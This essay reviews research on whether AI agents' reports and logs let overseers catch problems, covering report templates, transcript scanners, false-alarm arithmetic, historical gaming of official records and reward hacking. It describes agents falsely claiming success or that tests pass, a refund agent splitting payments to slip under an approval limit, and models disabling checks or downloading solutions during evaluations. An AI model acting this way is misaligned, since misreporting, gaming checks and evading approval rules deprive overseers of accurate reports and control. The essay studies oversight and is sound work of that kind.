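Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, tested whether a template makes reports more truthful. They gave six models 100 invented tasks in which a necessary tool had already failed, and collected 3,600 responses. Each model did every task with ordinary instructions, with a general instruction to be open about failures, and with a template containing four fields: status, evidence, limitation and next action. False claims of success fell from 22.8% with ordinary instructions to 9.3% with the general instruction and 0.8% with the template.

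That is a large improvement, but much of it came from tasks that encouraged false answers. With ordinary instructions, false success in the first three models tested reached 85% when the user demanded a choice between fixed answers, but was near zero when the user applied no pressure. Because the template also added its own wording and rules, the experiment can't show whether the four fields caused the improvement.

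Neither experiment included a long session like the refund session, where most of the work goes well and the problem lies in how the agent did one part of it. Every run in Schmalbach's study succeeded, so the agents had no failures to disclose, while every task in Zhu and colleagues' study had failed, so the template couldn't suppress a true claim of success. The experiments therefore don't show whether the refund agent would disclose the split payment under "limitation" or write "none".

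### Writing the report from the log

Software could fill in the important fields instead. For the refund session, a short program that reads the action log could produce this:

- **Refund requests:** 11, of which 10 succeeded and 1 was refused for lack of a manager's approval
- **Customers paid:** 9, with a highest total of $320 for one customer
- **Files exported:** 1, a customer list in a shared folder
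- **Emails sent:** 1

This is hardly longer than the agent's message, and it would give the manager good reason to ask about the $320. The agent could still add an explanation, which the reader would see beside facts the agent didn't select. The program would need the tool arguments, which OpenTelemetry leaves out by default, and it would repeat any error in the log.

*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes keeping the agent's own account but checking it against other records. Three separate recorders capture the agent's tool requests, commands and file changes. After the session, another program, not the agent, compares these records with the agent's account and saves a score for how well they agree.

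There is less evidence for reports written from logs than for templates. LEDGER's two demonstrations show that software can build a readable account from session records, but LEDGER did not measure whether readers caught more mistakes. Someone must also decide in advance which actions the report will include. If the shop's program had listed only refunds and emails, its report would have left out the export too.

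## Can overseers find what matters in millions of logged actions?

To find something that no report lists, an overseer has to search the logs, which are long. According to Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts docent*, which introduces a tool for reading them, one transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens. In *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, describes 6,390 transcripts it collected from one set of hacking exercises, many of them as long as a novel.

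Suppose the shop in the refund session grows into a chain whose agents handle a million sessions a year. At 14 calls per session, the agents would log 14 million actions. A person who spent one minute on each session would need almost 17,000 hours, or roughly nine years of full-time work, to review them all.

### How developers cope

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 regular users of coding agents in July and August 2025. These developers rarely followed the action log while an agent worked, and those who did mostly skimmed it. Some noticed trouble only because a run was taking unusually long.

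Afterwards, they relied on other evidence instead of the record. Several treated the agent's plan as an account of what it had done, or took passing tests as proof that the code was right. They skimmed summaries for anything odd, and tended to trust the agent when the subject was new to them. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after checking that the lines "looked legit".

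An agent's plan is an unreliable shortcut, since agents in the SWE-chat sessions dropped more than a quarter of their planned steps. Tests are safer, provided that someone has checked what they cover and that they ran. In one session that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined, the agent reported "All tests pass", but the only commands in the log were text searches of the test files.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company, and most gave their agents small tasks whose results they could check quickly. One still read and approved every line of serious work. Reading every line gets harder as sessions grow longer, and attention may fade anyway. Catalan, Monderin and Dizon (2026), in *I'm Not Reading All of That*, found that engineers' engagement with a coding agent declined as the task progressed, in a study of only four people.

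### Does a better display help?

People can also miss an agent's mistakes even when they look at its record. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent worked in a web browser through Magentic-UI, an interface that lists every step with an explanation and keeps screenshots. Participants found the list wordy and repetitive.

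In the first study, participants gave the agent three errands at once. One was to work out what a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent had guessed the child's price because it couldn't find it. Three participants noticed the guess, but none of them reached the right answer. In another errand, the log recorded three items added to a food order when the basket contained only two, and the participant believed the log.

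The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished run. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked statements to evidence, and a checklist set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised that it was wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Each format was tested on different tasks, so the differences may partly reflect task difficulty. The flowchart's emphasis on process may also have contributed, because people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable.

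In the third study, the researchers compared the plain trace with a display that linked a checklist to the full trace. Each participant judged four answers with each display, and half the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Plain trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 |
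| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The gain in accuracy is two judgements out of 48. The published averages also imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the new one only helped them reject fewer right answers. People who missed an error were more confident with the new display, though the study is so small that the true effect on their confidence could be anything from negligible to very large.

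The checklist's green ticks may explain some of that confidence. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a tick. A similar display of the refund session could put a tick beside "refund all nine customers", and a manager might not check any further.

### What systematic reading finds

Overseers can instead search every log for particular kinds of behaviour. Most of the evidence for this comes from people who test agents. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that a test score alone can mislead in three ways. The score may not reflect what the agent can do, for instance if it found the answers online. The agent's performance on the test may not carry over to real use. An agent with a good score may also have taken costly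 or dangerous actions, such as refunding a customer more than double the correct amount.

Their main example is TAU-bench Airline, the set of 50 customer-service tasks on which Liu found errors in the stored records. They scored 13 models by how often each would succeed at a task on all five attempts. A model with a 90% chance of success on every attempt would score only 59% (0.9⁵). The models averaged 20.8%.

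The researchers then looked for broken tasks, starting with those that nearly every agent failed and on which stronger models did relatively badly. AI models read the logs, and the researchers checked each task by hand. They judged 25 of the 50 tasks flawed. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the airline's written policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database, tools or grading. The average score on the remaining 25 tasks was 40.0%.

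Some of this rise was inevitable, because dropping tasks that nearly everyone fails raises any average. The two averages imply a score of 1.6% on the dropped tasks. Impossible tasks would produce a score that low, but the search began with failures, so it was also unlikely to find tasks that were too easy. HAL's software wrote the logs for this study too, so anyone repeating it should first rule out the provenance errors that Liu found.

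In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed for something the policy forbade. The logs also showed that GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash in these tasks, although the two had similar scores. That difference would matter to a shop choosing a refund agent.

In AISI's hacking exercises, some low scores had little to do with skill. One agent refused to do the task in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered its provider's detector for policy violations in 30%. Two agents called a tool in fewer than half their turns, although their instructions required a call in every turn.

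High scores can mislead too. Hamin and Edelman of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) report that the center searched its own test logs for cheating. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how evaluators built it. CAISI found that GPT-5 had downloaded a published solution to a hacking puzzle, and that o4-mini had disabled a failing check in code it was supposed to fix. GPT-4o was supposed to crash a server by exploiting a particular flaw, but instead flooded it with random data until it stopped responding.

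Successful cheating of each kind appeared in 0.1% to 0.3% of logs on two public tests and in 4.8% on an internal one. People confirmed every successful case, but the search may have missed others, so the true rates could be higher.

Someone reading a few logs at random would probably miss behaviour this rare. If it appears in 0.1% of logs, a person who reads 100 has about a 10% chance of seeing it, and needs to read about 3,000 for a 95% chance.

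### From a question to a tested label

To search that many logs, an overseer needs a scanner, meaning any automated method for detecting a pattern in them. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) explains how to build one. Its worked example is an investigation into why models did worse than expected on a set of hacking puzzles. The right-hand column of this table applies the same steps to the shop.

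| Step | The hacking puzzles | The shop |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the purpose | Check whether the scores can be trusted | Check whether agents follow the approval rule |
| 2. Prepare the logs | Put 1,247 complete transcripts in one database | Collect refund sessions with amounts and customer codes |
| 3. Explore them | Read low-scoring runs, some of which contain refusals | Read sessions in which the software refused a refund |
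| 4. Refine the question | Do refusals explain the failures? | Do agents make smaller payments to get round the limit? |
| 5. Build a scanner | Have a language model assign one of four labels | Add up refunds per customer, and have a model label unclear cases |
| 6. Validate it | Compare its labels with a researcher's | Compare its labels with a manager's |
| 7. Use the results | Count refusals and rerun the affected tasks | Review the payments and repair the refund tool |

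The researchers' first scanner simply searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". It found a few refusals but missed others, because models refused in varied language. They replaced it with a language model and a written guide to four labels:

- **No refusal:** the agent makes a real attempt.
- **Partial refusal:** it objects but still makes useful progress.
- **Indirect refusal:** it avoids the task without openly refusing.
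- **Critical refusal:** it keeps refusing and never attempts the task.

In trial runs, the scanner sometimes began solving the puzzle itself, so the researchers reworded its instructions to make clear that it should only grade the transcript.

The researchers then compared the scanner's labels with a researcher's on 400 samples. The scanner had an F1 score of 0.998 out of 1 for detecting whether the agent had refused at all, and it matched the researcher's choice among the four labels 99.0% of the time. But the paper names GPT-5 as the scanner in one sentence and Sonnet 4 in the next, so it's unclear which model produced these scores. The researchers also revised a definition after seeing the results and tested again on the same samples, which can make a scanner look better than it is.

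If a scanner reports only the sessions it flags, reviewers can't tell what it misses. Dubois and colleagues therefore advise reading a sample of unflagged sessions too. They also recommend revalidating the scanner whenever its model changes, because another model may apply the same guide differently.

### Simplifying the log a second time

AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* defines a scanner as a function that turns part of a transcript into "a legible result". This is legibility in Scott's sense. The log already omits much of what happened, and the scanner's label replaces most of the log with a word or a number. A dashboard then adds up the labels, so a manager can compare thousands of sessions at a glance without seeing how the labels were defined.

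Changing those definitions can change the totals even if every agent behaves as before. When Dubois and colleagues revised their guide, they widened "indirect refusal" to include agents that gave up and claimed the puzzle was unsolvable, which could raise the number of refusals counted. An agent that correctly reported a broken test machine might also count as refusing.

A narrow definition can leave a violation out of a scanner's results. To measure how often agents gave in to customers, Kirgis and colleagues set their scanner to report a broken rule only if the customer had pressed for it. Nobody pressed the refund agent to split the payment, so this scanner would label the session "no match". The label would be correct under that definition, but a manager who saw zero matches under a heading such as "policy violations" would wrongly conclude that the agent had broken no rules.

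Labels can also be wrong. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich asked an AI model whether the log supported each claim in an agent's report, then checked 99 of its answers by hand:

| Human coder | AI accepted the claim | AI rejected the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 29 | 7 |
| Unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The AI accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the human coder found unsupported. A dashboard using the AI's labels would show support for 67% of these claims, compared with 36% by the human's count. The two agreed on 56% of the claims, but they would have agreed on about 45% by chance. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

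κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Here it was 0.185, and the researchers drew no conclusions from the AI's count of unsupported claims. The refusal scanner's near-perfect result is therefore little evidence of how well an AI model will answer a different question.

Some critics object that somebody still has to check the AI scanners. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one behaviour in a fixed text is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. Their airline study gives this reply mixed support. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24 of the 25 flawed tasks and GPT-5 found 23, but they also flagged 9 and 12 of the 25 sound ones, respectively. People didn't fully agree either, as a team at Amazon had checked the same tasks by hand and reached the same verdict on 41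 of the 50. The scanners were useful for deciding what a person should read, but they could not replace human review.

### Finding 100 bad sessions in a million

A scanner's false alarms matter far more when the behaviour it looks for is rare. Suppose that 100 of the shop's million sessions contain a split refund, and that a scanner detects 90% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless sessions.

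| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split refund | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flags are right, or about one in 112. In general, if p is the share of sessions that are bad, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

(p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

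Because split refunds are so rare, the false-alarm rate largely determines what share of flags are useful. Raising detection from 90% to 99% would find nine more split refunds, while cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% would remove about 9,000 useless flags.

Validation results need careful reading because of the same arithmetic. In the airline study, 73% of Sonnet 4.5's flags were right, but half the tasks were flawed. Its false-alarm rate was 36%, and at that rate a scanner would flag about 360,000 of the shop's harmless sessions.

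The shop could narrow the search by scanning only the 20,000 sessions in which the software refused a refund. If 80 of the 100 split refunds are in those sessions and the error rates stay the same, the scanner would correctly flag 72 sessions and falsely flag about 199. The scan would leave out the 20 split refunds by agents that never asked for the full amount, but a manager could read all 271 flagged sessions.

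### Adding a second reader

If the shop scans all million sessions instead, a manager who spends five minutes on each flag will need about 840 hours. A second scanner could read the flagged sessions before the manager does. If it has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first scanner's, it will flag 81 of the split refunds and about 100 of the harmless sessions. Almost half of the remaining flags will then be correct, and the manager can check them all in about 15 hours. However, the two scanners together will miss 19 split refunds.

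The calculation depends heavily on the two scanners making independent errors. If both wrongly flag the same kind of session, such as one with two proper refunds for two separate double charges, the second will repeat many of the first one's false alarms. If it confirms half of them, the manager will still have about 5,000 harmless sessions to read. A different kind of check, such as comparing the payments with the shop's register of approvals, would probably help more than another copy of the same model.

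CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how three AI models read each transcript. Each model receives a list of known ways to cheat, with examples, and information about the intended solution. Each gives a confidence score from 1 to 10, and CAISI reports cases that average at least 5. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with scanners that flag too much and then removing false alarms, because a person can discard a bad flag but never sees a case the scanner missed. CAISI found that the models were considerably more reliable when given information about the intended solution.

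### What random samples can find

Random samples are a poor way to find the split refunds themselves. A manager who read 1,000 of the million sessions would have only about a 10% chance of seeing one. Seeing none would still be compatible with about 3,000 split refunds across the million.

Sampling the unflagged sessions to count the scanner's misses is harder still. Only 10 of those 989,911 sessions contain a split refund, so the manager would have to read about 256,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding one. A more practical method is to plant known cases. The shop could create 100 split refunds on test accounts, varying the amounts and wording, and count how many the scanner catches. The catch rate would be reliable only to the extent that the planted cases resemble real ones, and agents may split payments in ways nobody at the shop has imagined.

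A random sample is much better at finding common problems that no scanner was built to detect. The shop's scanner for split refunds would not flag the customer list that the agent exported in call 13. If 5% of sessions included an export like that, a manager who read 100 random sessions would have a 99% chance of seeing at least one.

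## How have people gamed official records, and when did it pay?

A log is harder to search when the people it describes know what the searchers want to see and benefit from supplying it. Governments have long had this problem with taxpayers, hospitals and their own officers, and some of these cases have good data.

### Houses with nine windows

France taxed doors and windows from the 1790s until 1917, which led householders to build with fewer of them. As Scott tells it in Cato Unbound, an assessor could estimate the size of a house by walking round it and counting the openings. The state could recover the lost revenue by charging more per opening, but the effects on rural people's health lasted more than a century. Scott doesn't say how many houses changed.

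England taxed windows from 1696 to 1851. Assessors could count windows from outside, whereas an earlier tax on hearths had required collectors to enter people's homes, which caused great resentment. But the number of windows was a crude guide to wealth. Adam Smith observed that a country house renting for £10 might have more windows than a London house renting for £500.

For *The Window Tax*, Schwab and Oates (2014) collected tax records from 1747 to 1757 for 493 houses, mostly in the market town of Ludlow. In those years, a household with nine windows paid no window tax, but one with ten paid sixpence for each window, so the tenth window cost five shillings a year. The rate per window rose again at 15 and 20 windows.

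| Higher rate began at | Houses two windows below | Houses one window below | Houses at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 windows | 4.3% | 18.9% | 4.3% |
| 15 windows | 6.1% | 17.8% | 1.6% |
| 20 windows | 3.4% | 6.5% | 1.0% |

In 1761 Parliament began to tax houses with eight windows. In a sample of 170 houses from the next few years, 28.2% had exactly seven windows, compared with 3.0% in an earlier sample. The samples come from different counties, but local building habits are unlikely to explain why the peak in window counts moved to just below the new threshold.

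Householders could avoid the tax by having fewer windows or by only appearing to. Before 1747 many of them disguised or boarded up windows until the collector had gone, and assessors often took bribes. A law of that year set a fine of 20 shillings for each blocked window that a householder reopened without telling the surveyor. In general, cheating pays if

gain > cost of cheating + (chance of detection × penalty)

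Hiding one window of a ten-window house saved five shillings. Ignoring the cost of the boards, the fine meant that hiding it lost money on average once the chance of detection passed 5/20, or one in four. Bricking up the window permanently saved the same five shillings at no risk, and the assessor's count was then correct.

Better enforcement could therefore make the record accurate while people still altered their houses to reduce their tax. In Schwab and Oates's rough simulation, 29.7% of households cut their windows to nine or 14 because of the tax. Those who cut to nine paid no tax but lost light and air. In 1781 a doctor traced a typhus outbreak that killed 52 people in Carlisle to a house where six poor families lived with every nonessential window blocked.

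Sometimes people change the record without changing what it measures. Schwab and Oates cite evidence from France, whose army did not conscript men shorter than 1.57 metres. Its measurements show too many men just below that height and too few just above it. Since the men could not change their actual height, either they stooped or the people measuring them helped by recording a lower figure.

### Ambulances that arrived in eight minutes

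From 2001 to 2005, the government published annual ratings of England's health service trusts, the local organisations that ran hospitals, ambulances and other services. Each trust received between zero and three stars, based largely on its performance against a few key targets. Newspapers printed the results, and the chief executives of zero-star trusts risked losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006) call this system "targets and terror" in *What's Measured Is What Matters*.

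Ambulance trusts had to reach 75% of category A calls, which might be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) compares the results for these calls with those for less urgent calls, which had no eight-minute target.

| Calls reached within eight minutes | 2000–01 | 2004–05 |
|---|---|---|
| Category A: trusts above 75% | 3 of 32 | 26 of 31 |
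| Category A: worst and best trust | 42% and 87% | 68% and 88% |
| Less urgent calls: trusts above 75% | 1 of 32 | 1 of 31 |
| Less urgent calls: worst and best trust | 35% and 82% | 27% and 85% |

Wales adopted the same target for category A calls but did not publish star ratings. Its ambulance service never reached 75%. The Welsh government lowered the target to 65% and then to 60%. The service missed those targets too, even though it spent more per head than rural services in England.

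Some of the English improvement was false. Recorded response times normally thin out gradually as the minutes pass, but at some trusts they piled up just before eight minutes and dropped sharply just after. Inspectors used the pattern of calls in the minute before the deadline to predict how many should appear in the minute after it, and then looked for a shortfall. They concluded that about a third of trusts had "corrected" some times by hand. (One trust had a peak at every full minute, which turned out to be careless rounding.)

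The inspectors estimated that even the most dramatic corrections raised a trust's reported performance by at most 6%, while trusts had improved by up to 20% since 1999. On those figures, most of the gain was real. There is more reason to doubt which calls the trusts counted, because each trust decided for itself which calls were life-threatening (category A), and the share of emergency calls in that category varied fivefold. After a tip from whistle-blowers, a 2006 audit found that six of 31 trusts had misrecorded response times. Some had changed a call's category after the ambulance arrived. In Wiltshire, staff altered the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006, up to three years after inspectors had identified that trust as one of the worst offenders.

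Hospital emergency departments had a target of limiting patients' stays to four hours. The share of patients who stayed longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004, even though more people were coming in. In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96% of patients had spent less than four hours there, but only 77% of patients said so in an independent survey. Patients misremembering their stays may explain part of the difference. The survey figure had risen from 69% two years earlier, so patients also reported an improvement.

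To meet a target for seeing emergency patients quickly, some hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the period when officials measured performance. Others kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until the emergency department was confident of seeing them in time. To meet a separate target for finding emergency patients a bed, some hospitals put trolleys in hallways and called them beds.

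In the case of most serious harm that Bevan and Hood describe, the reported figures were accurate. An eye department met its waiting-time target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

Deliberate falsification was less common than error. When auditors spot-checked waiting lists at 41 trusts in 2002, they found mistakes in at least one measure at 19 trusts and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. But nobody audited the figures systematically, so the true extent is unknown. Bevan and Hood suggest that ministers may have preferred not to check, because they too benefited from good results.

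A later review tried to bring the ambulance target closer to its purpose. According to Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service*, the new target for life-threatening calls measured when the right vehicle arrived. This prevents a trust from meeting the target by sending whatever vehicle is nearest, but it still relies on staff to record the time honestly.

### Hamlets graded from A to E

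In January 1967 the US mission in South Vietnam began using the Hamlet Evaluation System to track pacification, the effort to win control of rural areas from the Viet Cong. Every month, the American adviser in each district graded every hamlet on a standard worksheet that covered matters such as Viet Cong attacks, schools, health care and public works. An A meant that a hamlet was completely pacified, and an E was the lowest grade short of Viet Cong control. Provincial staff reviewed the worksheets, and computers in Saigon combined the results from thousands of hamlets.

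Under a contract with the US Army, Pool, Fowler and colleagues (1968) checked the hamlet grades in *Hamlet Evaluation System Study*. They interviewed advisers in 40 districts and found that many had limited knowledge of what they were grading. Twenty-two of the 40 knew no Vietnamese, and 30 relied partly on the Vietnamese district chief. Of the six advisers with 80 or more hamlets to grade, only one visited at least 80% of them.

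Vietnamese students separately interviewed 543 residents and 66 officials in 106 hamlets. The researchers converted the answers into grades on the advisers' scale and calculated their correlation with the advisers' grades. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of grades rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means no relationship.

| Source of the comparison grades | All topics | Security | Development |
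|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 0.07 | not available | not available |
| Hamlet chiefs | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Researchers, using both sets of interviews | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.14 |

The advisers' grades came within one letter of the residents' in 68.9% of hamlets, but chance would have produced 66.8%. Pool and colleagues still considered the system "basically sound" for following trends across the country and its districts. They noted that their own comparison grades were unreliable too. Interviewers also couldn't enter the most dangerous hamlets, and leaving out one end of a scale tends to lower a correlation. These points are fair, but they support the security grades much better than the development grades, on which advisers were also noticeably more optimistic than anyone else.

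Advisers don't seem to have graded optimistically to get promoted. Provincial staff said they did not use progress in the grades to judge advisers, and only one adviser said that his superior's likely reaction had affected his grades. Advisers' own statements are weak evidence here, but the records support them, since grades did not climb steadily over an adviser's tour. The errors probably came more from what advisers couldn't see. The researchers warned that promotion could become a motive as the report grew more prominent, and recommended that the army judge advisers on candour and accuracy instead of progress.

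Later assessments are mixed. *Computing Counterinsurgency* (Feichtinger, 2022) concludes that the system influenced important decisions but couldn't adequately capture the war's changes, especially the movement of refugees. *Embracing the Fog of War* (Connable, 2012) finds weaknesses in centralised, quantitative assessment in both Vietnam and Afghanistan, and proposes assessments that consider local context. *The Haunting Rhymes of America's Wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan* (Bithorn, 2014) argues for bringing back a similar system, because the measures in Afghanistan focused too heavily on enemy activity. Scholars have also found the old data useful. *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam* (Kalyvas and Kocher, 2009) finds that killings of civilians depended on how much territory each side controlled, as existing theories predicted.

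### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

The economist Charles Goodhart drew a general rule from the British government's attempts to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply. He wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed on it for control ...". Two things that have moved together for years may stop doing so when somebody tries to use one to control the other.

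Bevan and Hood discuss Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998. A statistical method that an official inquiry later recommended would have flagged him in 1988 from the number of deaths at his practice. But Shipman seems to have been able to stop killing when he thought he was under suspicion. If he had known how many deaths would trigger an alarm, he would probably have stayed below that number.

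The psychologist Donald Campbell put more emphasis on the harm to the work itself. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), he argued that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it will be to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The altered ambulance times fit the first effect, and the cancelled eye appointments fit the second.

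Neither law says how large the effect will be, or when using a measure is still worthwhile. Economists have tried to work that out.

### The task that nobody counts

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom model an employee who divides effort between several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. Suppose a shop employs a clerk to close complaints, which it can count, and to check that refunds are proper, which it can't. The clerk is content to work eight hours a day and doesn't mind how they are divided. A closed complaint is worthless to the shop without a check, so let the value of a day's work be

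hours spent closing × hours spent checking

Suppose the value of a clerk's work is the number of hours spent closing complaints multiplied by the number spent on other tasks. On a fixed wage, the clerk divides an eight-hour day evenly, as the shop asks, and produces 4 × 4 = 16. If the shop adds a bonus for each closed complaint, the clerk earns more by spending every hour closing complaints, and may stay two extra hours to close more. The time spent closing complaints would then rise from four hours to ten, but the value of the work would fall to 10 × 0 = 0. Holmström and Milgrom prove that in a case like this it is best to pay no bonus, even if the count of closed complaints is perfectly accurate.

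Usually the choice is less stark. If the employee doesn't need compensation for risk, their model gives this rule for the best bonus on one unit of measured work:

best bonus = v₁ − k × v₂

v₁ is the value of one more unit of measured work, v₂ is the value of one unit of unmeasured work, and k is how much unmeasured work the employee drops for each extra measured unit. If a closed complaint is worth $10, an unmeasured check is worth $8, and the clerk drops half a check for every extra complaint closed, the best bonus is $10 − 0.5 × $8 = $6 per complaint. If a check is worth $20, the best bonus is zero. The bonus should be smaller when the count is unreliable, because the clerk's pay then depends on luck.

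The two tasks can also help each other. If closing complaints made the clerk better at spotting improper refunds, k would be negative and the shop should pay a bonus larger than $10. A measure is therefore most dangerous when the work it counts competes with important work that nobody records, as new appointments competed with follow-ups at the eye department.

Adding more measures may not solve the problem. Bevan and Hood conclude from the model that neither a few good measures nor a larger number of poor ones will prevent serious distortion.

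### Watching the decision instead of the result

A record can also distort behaviour even when no bonus depends on it. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005), the economist Andrea Prat found that watching what experts do, rather than the results, can be harmful when the experts want to appear capable. They may ignore useful information and do what observers expect of a capable person.

In an invented example, a standard treatment is right for 70% of a hospital's patients, and the other 30% need an unusual one. Half the doctors always recognise which treatment a patient needs, and the other half are right 80% of the time. No doctor knows which group they are in.

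The better doctors give the standard treatment to the 70% of patients who need it. The weaker ones give it to 80% of the patients who need it and 20% of those who don't, which is 62% of all patients (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). An observer who sees only the choice of treatment will therefore put the chance that a doctor is one of the better ones at 53% after a standard treatment and 44% after an unusual one.

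Suppose a doctor sees signs that a patient needs the unusual treatment. Such signs are right about 79% of the time, but a doctor who cares only about reputation will still choose the standard treatment. If every doctor does this, some patients get the wrong care and the hospital learns nothing about its doctors from their choices. If the hospital instead finds out later which treatment each patient needed, the doctor does best to follow the signs. Prat's model shows that watching actions can lead doctors to ignore such signs, but not how often this happens in practice.

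For *The Transparency Paradox* (2012), Ethan Bernstein studied a huge mobile phone factory in southern China that was laid out so managers could easily see the lines. Researchers who took jobs there learned that workers had developed faster methods but used the official ones when managers were near, because explaining an improvement to a manager took time and might lead to trouble.

Bernstein then put curtains around four randomly chosen production lines and compared them with lines that remained in view. The curtained lines produced as much as 10 to 15% more after the first week and kept their lead over the five months of the experiment. The factory still counted each line's output, so managers could see how much the workers produced even though they could no longer watch them work.

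Four lines in one factory are a small sample. The curtains also shut out distractions and may have brought the workers on each line closer together, so we can't credit the whole gain to hidden improvements in method. Still, the experiment is good evidence that close observation can lower performance even when workers have nothing shameful to hide.

### What makes gaming pay

Four conditions make gaming more likely: a known threshold, a reward tied to the record, entries written by the people being observed, and no independent check. The three official records differed in how many of these conditions they met.

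| | Window tax, 1747–57 | Ambulance targets | Hamlet grades, 1967 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known threshold | Yes | Yes | No pass mark |
| Reward tied to the record | Lower tax | Stars and managers' jobs | Little sign of one |
| Who wrote the entries | Outside assessors | The trusts themselves | Advisers, about their own districts |
| Independent check | Surveyors and fines | Occasional | One field study |
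| Result | Fewer windows | Faster responses and altered times | Poor accuracy but no clear inflation |

Whether people respond, and roughly how far they go, seems to depend on the threshold and the reward. Most trusts that met the ambulance target did not exceed it by much. Bevan and Hood describe a related habit among Soviet factory directors, who took care to beat their production plan only slightly because planners based next year's target on this year's output.

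The easiest response to an official record depends partly on who writes the entry and whether anyone checks it. English householders couldn't fill in the assessor's form, so many changed their houses. Ambulance staff could change either the service or the time on the form. When altering the entry is easy and detection is unlikely, the inequality for hidden windows implies that cheating is worthwhile even for a small gain.

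Even when false entries are blocked, people may change the thing being measured in a harmful way. Whether they do depends on how closely the measure matches its purpose. *Buenas Notches*, Joel Slemrod's study of tax thresholds, mentions blood donors in Italy, who receive public recognition if they give often enough. Their donations cluster around the thresholds for recognition, much as English houses clustered around nine windows. But a donor can't reach a threshold without giving blood, which is what the organisers want.

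Public records have improved hospital care too. In a Wisconsin experiment that Bevan and Hamblin describe, researchers published a ranking of 24 hospitals, gave a second group a private report, and gave a third nothing. The publicly ranked hospitals made significantly greater efforts to improve. Patients did not move to the better hospitals, so the managers seem to have acted to protect their reputations. In 1989, New York State began publishing death rates after heart surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were, and by 1992 it had the lowest adjusted rate in the country. That case is more disputed because surgeons could also lower their rates by turning away high-risk patients.

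Bevan and Hamblin argue that a measure nobody has reason to game probably won't change much either. They propose designing the checks together with the target. Bevan and Hood suggest regular audits of the data, random visits by inspectors, and some uncertainty about exactly what the inspectors will measure and when.

The shop in the refund session could do this without keeping its rule secret. The $200 limit is known, and the agent's two payments of $160 each fell below it, just as nine windows fell below ten. If the shop sent a random tenth of smaller refunds to a manager, the manager would see at least one of the two payments in a split refund 19% of the time (1 − 0.9²). By the same inequality, the penalty would have to be more than five times the gain to make splitting unprofitable on average. A clerk could be dismissed, but an AI agent's gain and penalty both depend largely on what its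 training rewarded.

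## What happens when AI agents are judged by their records?

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and a grader scores each attempt. The grader may be a program, a person or another AI model, and it usually works from a record such as a transcript or test results. Training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in high-scoring attempts. If a trick raises the score without improving the work, training reinforces the trick too. AI researchers call such tricks reward hacking.

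An agent can also adapt to a check within one session, without further training. The refund agent may have done so after call 10, when the refusal showed it the limit. In *Why do models task game*, a study of models that exploit loopholes in their tasks, DeepSeek v4 Pro's behaviour depended partly on its beliefs about oversight and the grader's capability. OpenAI notes that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of some misbehaviour tests.

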